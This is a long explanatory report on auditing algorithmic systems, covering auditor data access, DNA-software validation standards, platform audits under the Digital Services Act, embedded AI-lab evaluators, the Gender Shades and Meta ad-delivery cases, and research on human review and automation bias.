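The same levels of access exist in hiring. An auditor can calculate the impact ratios that New York requires from totals. If the auditor has a record for each applicant, they can test the cut-off the employer actually used, or compare groups that the law does not mention, such as older and younger applicants. An auditor who can run the software can also change one detail in an application, such as a gap in employment, and see whether the score falls.

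Auditors with no ties to the organisation seldom get this much access. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) note in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* that these auditors often have to work from public data or build their own imitation of the algorithm. These methods produce weaker evidence and can expose the auditors to legal retaliation. In finance, by contrast, the law gives regulated audit authorities a right to information.

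#### Simulating audits with imperfect data

Zaccour and colleagues at the University of Oxford simulated audits to find out how different forms of data change the results. Their auditors looked for disparities between groups, such as bias towards White defendants in a tool that advises on parole.

One option is to share only totals, protected by differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to each figure so that it is hard to work out anything about one person. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors could still measure fairness accurately on a range of metrics. However, the noise distorts rates more for small groups. Suppose it usually moves a count by one or two people. If a tool selected 400 of 1,000 women, the selection rate would hardly change from 40%. If it selected 8 of 20 Black women, the published rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

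Totals also restrict an auditor to the groups and questions the organisation chose in advance. They can reveal a disparity but rarely explain it. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want public totals to be a minimum requirement that supplements auditors' access to individual records.

Under European data protection law, organisations that share individual records with an auditor should include no more personal data than the purpose requires (data minimisation). If an organisation applies this principle too strictly, the auditor may not receive some of the information the software used. In the simulations, such gaps could distort the results, and were more likely to hide a disparity than to exaggerate one. A disparity found in incomplete records therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exists. The simulations covered differences between groups,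 so the same may not be true of other faults.

Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors who used synthetic data tended to underestimate bias, and they call such data a misleading tool for audits. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that a computer generates to resemble real ones. The generator can miss the subtle patterns that make up a social disparity, even though the records seem to offer individual-level detail without exposing anybody.

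#### Secrecy, privacy and security

Organisations have serious reasons to limit access. A vendor may have spent years on a model that a rival could copy. Applicants gave their details to an employer and may not want strangers to read them. Someone who knows exactly how a fraud detector works may learn to evade it.

These are stronger arguments against publishing the information than against showing it to an auditor who must keep it confidential. Financial auditors routinely read commercially sensitive accounts. For personal data, Zaccour and colleagues recommend secure environments, where an auditor can analyse the real records remotely but cannot remove them. The reporters who investigated Amsterdam's welfare model had no such environment and had to trust tests the city ran for them.

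Even with a secure environment, an auditor has to trust the organisation to some extent, because the organisation decides which records to put there. The auditor would need a way to check for omissions, such as comparing the number of records with the number of decisions the organisation made that year. This practical difficulty does not justify refusing access altogether.

### The standard: testing DNA software

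Even an independent auditor with full access needs a standard to test against. Crime laboratories in the United States use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret complex DNA samples, such as mixtures of several people's DNA. An analyst enters the sample data, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of the number of contributors, and the software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases.

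In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for testing this software. A laboratory must run its own tests before it uses the software in criminal cases. The main purpose is to find the software's limits, so that analysts know which kinds of sample it can handle reliably in their laboratory.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as audits and examines five public reports on STRmix, totalling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's laboratory, and the others from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach, Florida. The researchers listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, then looked in each report for a passage that could count as meeting each requirement. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the reading most generous to the laboratory. On that reading, all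 five reports complied.

The researchers then compared the reports with the standard's aims and found that every stage of the audits fell short. One aim was for laboratories to test the whole process, including the analyst. Analysts often misjudge how many people contributed to a sample. In one New York test, they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples that contained five people's DNA, and some of those errors led the software to miss a true contributor. But in their tests, the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the correct number, which nobody knows in a real case.

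New York's report also said that a trained analyst would notice certain wrong results and rerun the software. That may be true, but the laboratory had not tested this. False matches are more likely between relatives because they share more DNA, but only two of the five reports described samples designed to test for this. A Colorado memo suggests that the software's developer may have carried out much of the audit itself.

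Most seriously, none of the reports used the errors found in testing to limit when analysts could use the software. The standard's loose wording made this possible. Its instructions are often to "consider" or "address" a subject, with no minimum test specified. It also requires test samples to represent the samples that a laboratory intends to analyse, but does not require the laboratory to state what those are, so an outsider cannot check whether the laboratory met the requirement.

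Defendants can use these limits to challenge evidence. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the DNA samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In a third, the court treated compliance with ASB and other standards as a reason to admit the evidence. If a laboratory states no limits, defendants lose the argument that succeeded in the first two cases, but the prosecution can still cite the laboratory's compliance.

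The study shows what the standard permits but doesn't measure how often laboratories take advantage of it. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the reports are older than the standard. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. They estimate that about 100 such reports exist, so the five that laboratories chose to make public may not be typical. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence, so they know it unusually well but also have a professional stake.

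### Audit-washing

Audit-washing happens when an audit makes an inadequate system look credible. It is related to symbolic compliance, but it also needs an audience that believes the audit, such as a judge, a customer or a regulator. It can happen even when the auditor is honest. A laboratory could follow ASB 018, report its results accurately and still give a judge too much confidence in them.

Gujarat's old audits contained far more false information but probably misled fewer people, because the regulator already thought they were useless for enforcement and reviewed them as a formality. An audit backed by a respected standard can do more damage because readers have less reason to check the facts themselves.

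Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum tests and what should happen after a bad result. They also want people other than a standard's users to help write it, since users tend to prefer flexibility. Laboratories need some flexibility because their equipment and samples differ. But a standard could let each laboratory choose its own range of samples and still require it to state the range, have its own analysts test the software across that range and use the software only within it.

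### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit at least once a year. The audit, which the company pays for, examines how well the company meets its duties under the Act. Those duties include assessing and reducing the risks that its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content.

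The platform both chooses and pays the auditor. To protect independence, the Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform. The auditor also cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters during the previous year. These rules resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, where the limit was three years. The Act does not add random assignment, a central fund or routine repeat checks.

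Auditors under the Act have better access than those in most of the cases above, because the platform must give them all relevant data and let them into its premises. They can easily check whether a platform has a public archive of advertisements, but the Act also requires its measures against risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", which is much harder to judge because there are few agreed benchmarks.

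Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and several contained negative overall opinions. Failing a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a reader has to look at the conclusion on each duty to tell a small lapse from a serious one. After any opinion that is not fully positive, the platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not and what it will do instead.

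The European Commission can use the audit reports in its investigations and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025. But the Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared, so the case is poor evidence that audits lead to penalties.

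### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers began giving outside evaluators of their own choosing access to their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report METR published in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. All four can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can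 explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are less restrictive than those of June 2026, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about an OpenAI model.

A developer can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment without changing its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the report was redacted, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland,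 refused on 4 December, saying the missing information could help other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy did not prevent confidential disclosure to Parliament, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can also cut confidential passages from the public version of its audit, but it must send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator.

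## What happened to systems after they were audited

A system may stay exactly as it was even after an audit by someone with full access, a good standard and no ties to the company. To find out whether an audit helped anyone, a researcher has to measure the system before and after it, and compare the change with that in similar systems that nobody audited, because software often improves anyway. Even then, a better score on a test set doesn't prove that people got better results.

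Economists combine the before-and-after measurements in a calculation called difference in differences:

effect of audit = (audited after − audited before) − (unaudited after − unaudited before)

Suppose an audited hiring tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants before the audit and 10% after it, while unaudited tools go from 30% to 20%. The audited tool improved by 20 percentage points and the others by 10, so the estimated effect of the audit is the 10-point difference. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without an audit, which may be wrong. Auditors often pick the worst tools, which have the most room to improve. Unaudited companies may also repair their tools because they fear being audited next, and the estimate would then be too low. The experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat dealt with the first problem by choosing factories at random. Nobody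 appears to have done the same with AI audits.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that labels the face in a photograph as male or female. They ran products from Microsoft and IBM, along with Megvii's Face++, on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, and published the results in 2018 as *Gender Shades*. According to AI News, Microsoft's product correctly labelled every lighter-skinned man but only 79.2% of darker-skinned women. Face++ correctly labelled 65.5% of darker-skinned women.

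Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for their follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, and added Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The table combines that range with figures for individual companies from AI News and Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

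| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 3.1% or less |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | about 4% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | about 17% |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31% |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5% |

The two unknowns matter because Amazon could have improved as much as IBM from a worse starting point. To match IBM's improvement, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49%, and to match that of Face++, 61%. Guessing a person's sex at random would give an error rate of 50%, so general progress could perhaps explain IBM's result, but hardly that of Face++.

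The follow-up used the same photographs as the first audit, so the companies could have tuned their software to them. Later work suggests that the improvement was real but narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) tested face-analysis products on different pictures and again found smaller disparities at the companies that earlier audits had named. These now included Amazon, which had also updated its product after the results came out. But Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task that outsiders had publicly tested. *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may encourage companies to fix only what the auditors measured.

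These tests also did not examine how the software was used afterwards. A customer may have gone on using an old version, and a face classifier that works equally well on everyone can still help a government watch people who have done nothing wrong. In some cases the better response is to stop using the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts how Twitter did this with software that cropped pictures for previews, after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that it favoured white faces. Twitter began showing most pictures whole instead.

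### Housing advertisements on Facebook

A dispute over housing advertisements on Facebook illustrates almost every step between an outside test and a changed system. The advertiser sets a target audience, and Facebook's delivery software then selects which members of that audience see the ad. ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers could exclude users by race. Researchers wanted to know whether delivery would be skewed even when the advertiser excluded nobody.

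In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised several kinds of housing in North Carolina at the same time, to the same target audiences and with the same bidding strategy. Some of the ads reached an audience over 72% Black, and others an audience only 51% Black. The audiences for job ads diverged further. Ads for lumber industry jobs went to an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitorial jobs went to one over 65% female and over 75% Black.

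Competition from other advertisers could not explain these gaps, because all the job ads were competing for the same people at the same time. The researchers also ran ads with pictures so transparent that users saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the stereotypically masculine pictures to more men. Its software was apparently classifying the images before anyone clicked.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, shortly before the paper appeared, so this research did not start the government's case. The Justice Department took the case to court on 21 June 2022 and settled it within a week. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the Justice Department had challenged the options that let advertisers target people by protected traits, a tool that found users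 similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and the delivery software.

Claims Journal (2022) reported that Meta, formerly Facebook, denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed, and stopped using the tool for finding similar users in housing ads. It also agreed to build a system to correct skewed ad delivery, and a court would oversee the result until 27 June 2026.

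#### How the correction works

Meta launched its Variance Reduction System in January 2023. For each housing ad, the system compares two figures for every group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads that people in the target audience saw over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of this ad's impressions, meaning the number of times it appeared on somebody's screen. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

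variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios are 42% for Black users and 58% for White users, but 62% of an ad's impressions go to Black users and 38% to White users. The variance is ½ × (20% + 20%) = 20%, so a fifth of the impressions would have to move from Black users to White users to match the eligible ratios.

Facebook holds an automatic auction each time it has space for an ad. The new system raises or lowers a housing ad's bid in these auctions to reach more of the group that has seen it too little. It uses a summary of each user's behaviour to predict whether showing them the ad would reduce the variance, and it does not receive any individual's race or sex. Meta measures the totals by race using estimates based on surnames and postcodes.

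*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-week randomised experiment in which Meta tested the system. The proportion of ads with a variance above 10% was 76% lower for gender and 54% lower for race than in the control group. Meta published only these relative figures, so readers cannot tell how many ads exceeded 10% to begin with. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, had also helped to write the 2019 study that exposed the skew.

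The settlement set targets for the variance. The table shows what percentage of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions stayed within each limit, according to the first and fifth reports by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that acted as outside reviewer.

| Limit on variance | First report, 2023: target | Result | Fifth report, 2024: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
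| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but it proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports results that match Meta's to the last decimal place, which is unsurprising because Guidehouse repeated the calculation on totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data, but it did not buy ads to check how they were delivered.

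#### What independent tests found

For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Southern California ran 36 pairs of identical ads, spending $20 on each ad over 24 hours. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched on Meta's correction for discrimination in ad delivery. The ads were actually for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services, because Meta can reject undeclared housing ads.

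In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. The corrected variance was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. Variance by gender was mostly low even without the correction. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected ads. This makes some of the agreement automatic, since ads with similar delivery will always be close to their own average. The test shows that the system makes delivery more uniform, but it is weaker evidence that Meta is using the right target.

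The correction also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% on average and raised what advertisers paid for each person reached by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), a guide to the findings written for the advocacy group Upturn, the lawyer Ebadolahi objects to this "leveling down", in which nobody gains from a fairness measure.

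That objection is strongest for ads like this one, which was shown disproportionately to Black women before the correction. If an ad has been shown to disproportionately few Black users, the correction can still increase the number who see it. Suppose an ad would reach 300 Black users and 700 White users without the correction, and 902 people in total with it. If 42% of those 902 were Black, the ad would reach 379 Black users, 79 more than without the correction, and 523 White users, 177 fewer.

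Meta could probably avoid much of this loss. Imana and colleagues split the same $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Advertisers often can't split their budgets this way because they don't know their audience's demographics, a problem that *Into the Unknown* (2026) discusses. But Meta could use the demographic estimates it already makes.

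The settlement's targets count impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. They also count every ad equally, whatever its size. The 81% target for race would therefore allow Meta to leave the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that those ads would account for about 79% of all impressions. They found no evidence that Meta does this, but the reviewer does not check for it.

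Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, but in the researchers' test it had less effect on those than on housing ads. When the researchers declared their hair-product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% it reached with no correction. They used only one ad, with three repetitions, so the result needs a larger test. But the company, the ad and the name of the system were the same, and the main known difference was that a court could enforce the housing targets.

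The 2019 study and the 2025 tests both measured who saw ads. Neither tracked whether anyone went on to view or rent a home, so nobody knows whether the correction has helped Black families find homes. The court's oversight was due to end in June 2026, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have published results from after that date.

### Which audits went with change

Two well-known cases are too few to show how often audits lead to change. In *AI auditing*, the broadest attempt to find out, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, then examined selected work by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms, consultancies and companies.

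The researchers judged an audit's impact from its own report and from news coverage, looking for changes to the system, the organisation or the law. They deliberately defined impact generously, counting even press attention to a neglected harm. They did not measure any system before and after its audit.

Even by this generous standard, Birhane and colleagues found that concrete impact was fairly uncommon. Kun cites the same review to support the view that audits often bring significant sanctions and changes, but is describing audits outside universities, where the record is better. Journalists had the most impact. Their investigations led to lawsuits, regulatory action and the abolition of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients. Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, helped overturn the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades and stop another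 that the Home Office used to sort visa applications.

In successful audits, the auditors tended to name a particular product and company, say what should change, and give the findings to people who could press for that change. Birhane and colleagues thought these choices mattered more than whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company, or whether the audit came before or after launch. Many academic auditors did none of this. Only 14% of abstracts for studies that audited a product, model or algorithm contained the word "accountability".

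These findings are associations, and the sample favours some kinds of auditor. The journalism came from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets in the field, and reporters may choose stories about systems that are already in trouble. The academic search left out general journals such as *Science*, which published the study of the hospital software whose manufacturer helped test a better label. Raji co-wrote both the review and the Gender Shades follow-up, and the review's advice to name the target closely resembles the follow-up's conclusion.

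#### Audits with the people affected

Some auditors involve affected people from the start, by asking them which harms to look for or collecting evidence from them that the company would not provide. The Markup recruited Facebook users to donate data about what they saw, and used it to investigate discriminatory advertising. Researchers studying child-welfare software held workshops with families and front-line staff. These audits can uncover problems that comparing selection rates would not reveal, such as a family's fear that asking for help might raise its risk score.

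Eticas, a Spanish auditing group, has examined systems including social media and the ride-hailing apps Uber, Cabify and Bolt, but Birhane and colleagues could not establish what effect its audits had. The audits may have had little effect, or their effects may have gone unrecorded, since a company that quietly changes its software has little reason to credit its critics. Community groups also rarely have the money to repeat an audit a year later.

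### Whether audits protect bad systems

People who worry about audit-washing can point to HireVue, which commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit its hiring software and decided what the audit would cover. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. HireVue said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, so the audit may have had little to do with that decision. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presented a reviewer's first report as a step towards fairness, although the reviewer had not checked how many people the ads reached.

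Defenders of audits reply that systems change less when nobody audits them. Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named, had much higher error rates than two of the three companies it had named, and Amazon updated its product after it was named too. Nobody would have known that Meta's correction worked poorly for job and credit ads if outsiders had not bought ads to test it.

The defenders of audits have the better evidence, but almost all of it comes from audits that outsiders designed and published. It offers little support for audits that a company commissions, limits and advertises itself. A bad system may also survive because an audit improved it. If a city buys face-recognition cameras only after the vendor has fixed their accuracy for darker-skinned women, those women may be worse off than if the cameras had stayed too unreliable to buy.

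### A study that could measure the effect

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure what happened to people after an audit or a transparency rule. The tests by Imana and colleagues come closest, but they measure only who saw an ad. Controlled experiments are just as scarce in research on how companies practise responsible AI.

A regulator that cannot audit everyone at once could fill the gap cheaply. Suppose a city requires all employers that use hiring software to register, but has enough staff to audit only half of them each year. It could choose the first half by lot, collect the same hiring records from both halves, and compare them before auditing the second half. Every employer would still be audited, and the second group's records would show what happens without an audit.

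The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose employers select 40% of applicants from a disadvantaged group and an audit raises this to 44%. If each employer has 50 such applicants, and about 5% of the variation in who gets selected comes from differences between employers, the city would need around 165 employers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Researchers found only 31 organisations that had posted audits under New York's law in its first 16 months, so voluntary participation would not be enough. Measuring selection rates at every employer before the first audits would reduce the number of employers needed.

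If employers know that the city will judge them on impact ratios, they may improve only those, as the face-analysis companies seem to have done with gender classification. The city could therefore also ask experienced recruiters, without telling them which employers had been audited, to reread a random sample of rejected applications and count how many of the applicants should have had an interview.

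## Human review of automated decisions

A recruiter who rereads a rejected application can give that applicant an interview, which an audit cannot do. Almost every responsible-AI framework therefore relies on a person who can overrule the system. Human review seems to combine the consistency of software, which applies the same rule to everyone, with people's ability to notice when a rule doesn't fit someone's circumstances. It is also easy to adopt, because most organisations already have staff who make these decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

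Whether human review protects people depends largely on the reviewer's working conditions. A caseworker who has to clear 160 recommendations in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. She needs enough time to read the case, enough information to check the software's result, and the competence to judge it. She also needs authority to change the decision and confidence that her employer won't penalise her for disagreeing. A bad outcome counts as her mistake if she overruled the software, but she can point to the software if she approved its recommendation.

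In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright thinks this may be because a mistake has less serious consequences for a judge who followed a recommendation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

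The AI Act turns some of these conditions into law. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems such as CV-sorting software must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider either builds the safeguards into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

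- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For all high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

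These provisions cover competence and authority fairly well, and information to some extent. They do not mention how much time a reviewer should have, unless "support" includes it, and they do not protect a reviewer who disagrees. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the Act's approach to automation bias as an attempt to remove bias from the overseers themselves. The Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this bias, but a recruiter can be aware of it and still follow a bad ranking.

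Compliance is also difficult to test, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works and that staff attended a course, but somebody has to observe staff at work to find out whether they would overrule a wrong recommendation.

### Green's objection

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are bad at the oversight these policies require. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and some of those also let people request human intervention afterwards. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The sample is not representative, because ten of the texts concern American risk-assessment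 tools that were already controversial.

Rules against "solely" automated decisions are easy to evade, because an organisation can add an employee who clicks "approve". European regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, but none of the policies Green examined defines meaningful oversight precisely.

Even reviewers who try hard may not help. In the research Green cites, people struggled to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so they followed some they should have rejected and rejected some they should have followed. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. Explanations of an algorithm's result sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong. The type of explanation may matter, since *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for explanations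 about fairness in an experiment on parole decisions. Even so, Green points out that organisations often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, who had not chosen it. The police chief also blamed them for "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time, so an officer would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid mistakes.

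### What overruling does to the number of errors

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations about benefit claims, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers overturn 5% of the 1,000, regardless of whether the recommendations are right. On average, the 50 they overturn will include five wrong recommendations and 45 correct ones. This leaves 95 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 140.

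If *e* is the software's error rate and *r* is the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn at random, the error rate after review is:

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = e + r(1 − 2e)

This is higher than *e* whenever the software is right more than half the time. Reviewers reduce the number of errors only if they are right in more than half of the cases they overturn. The table shows the result of 50 overrides at different levels of reviewer skill.

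| Share of overrides that are justified | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The override rate is 5% in every row, so that figure alone cannot show whether review is working. Some European and British guidance nevertheless treats very frequent agreement between reviewers and the system as a sign that a decision is effectively automated. The table also counts all errors equally, which an agency may not want to do, because wrongly stopping a family's benefit can do far more harm than wrongly paying it for another month.

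In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in an American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done releasing the same share of defendants, and most made overrides that were no better than random. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm.

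The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm did not consider, such as substance abuse. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer other defendants. The authority to overrule an algorithm was therefore much less useful to judges who had nothing relevant to add.

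Reviewers also cannot correct a decision they never see. If an employer asks recruiters to check only the applicants its software ranks above the cut-off, they may catch people it overrated, but they will not find those it wrongly ranked below the cut-off. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, also argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

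### Experiments with biased recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well at the sums or repaid more.

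Of the participants, 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. People who decided alone favoured women and Germans, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

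These professionals often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the advice. The generic AI still changed the pattern of discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) cites the study as a reason not to rely on human checks alone.

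At the University of Washington, Wilson and colleagues found that people followed the AI's recommendations much more closely. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, had similar qualifications and men's names. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. The recommendations came from simulated AI systems with different racial preferences.

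Participants favoured neither White nor non-White candidates when the AI gave no recommendations or balanced ones. For high-status jobs, they chose a White majority about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the AI had milder biases, modelled on those of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. People who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them anyway, and previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

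The researchers had made the candidates about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break a tie. Reviewers would probably copy the AI less often if the candidates differed more, or if the reviewers had money at stake, as the European professionals did. But employers often have to choose between similarly qualified people, and a biased AI could exclude many of them without anyone choosing an obviously worse candidate.

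Wilson and colleagues also asked some participants to take a test of unconscious racial associations before reading the CVs. This raised the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by up to 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. Part of the change was a fall in the selection of Asian candidates for low-status jobs, which would not help those candidates.

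Two other findings are relevant to the design of a reviewer's screen. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations made people more inclined to say yes, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. Testing accuracy alone could miss this shift. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checking an AI's suggestions were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

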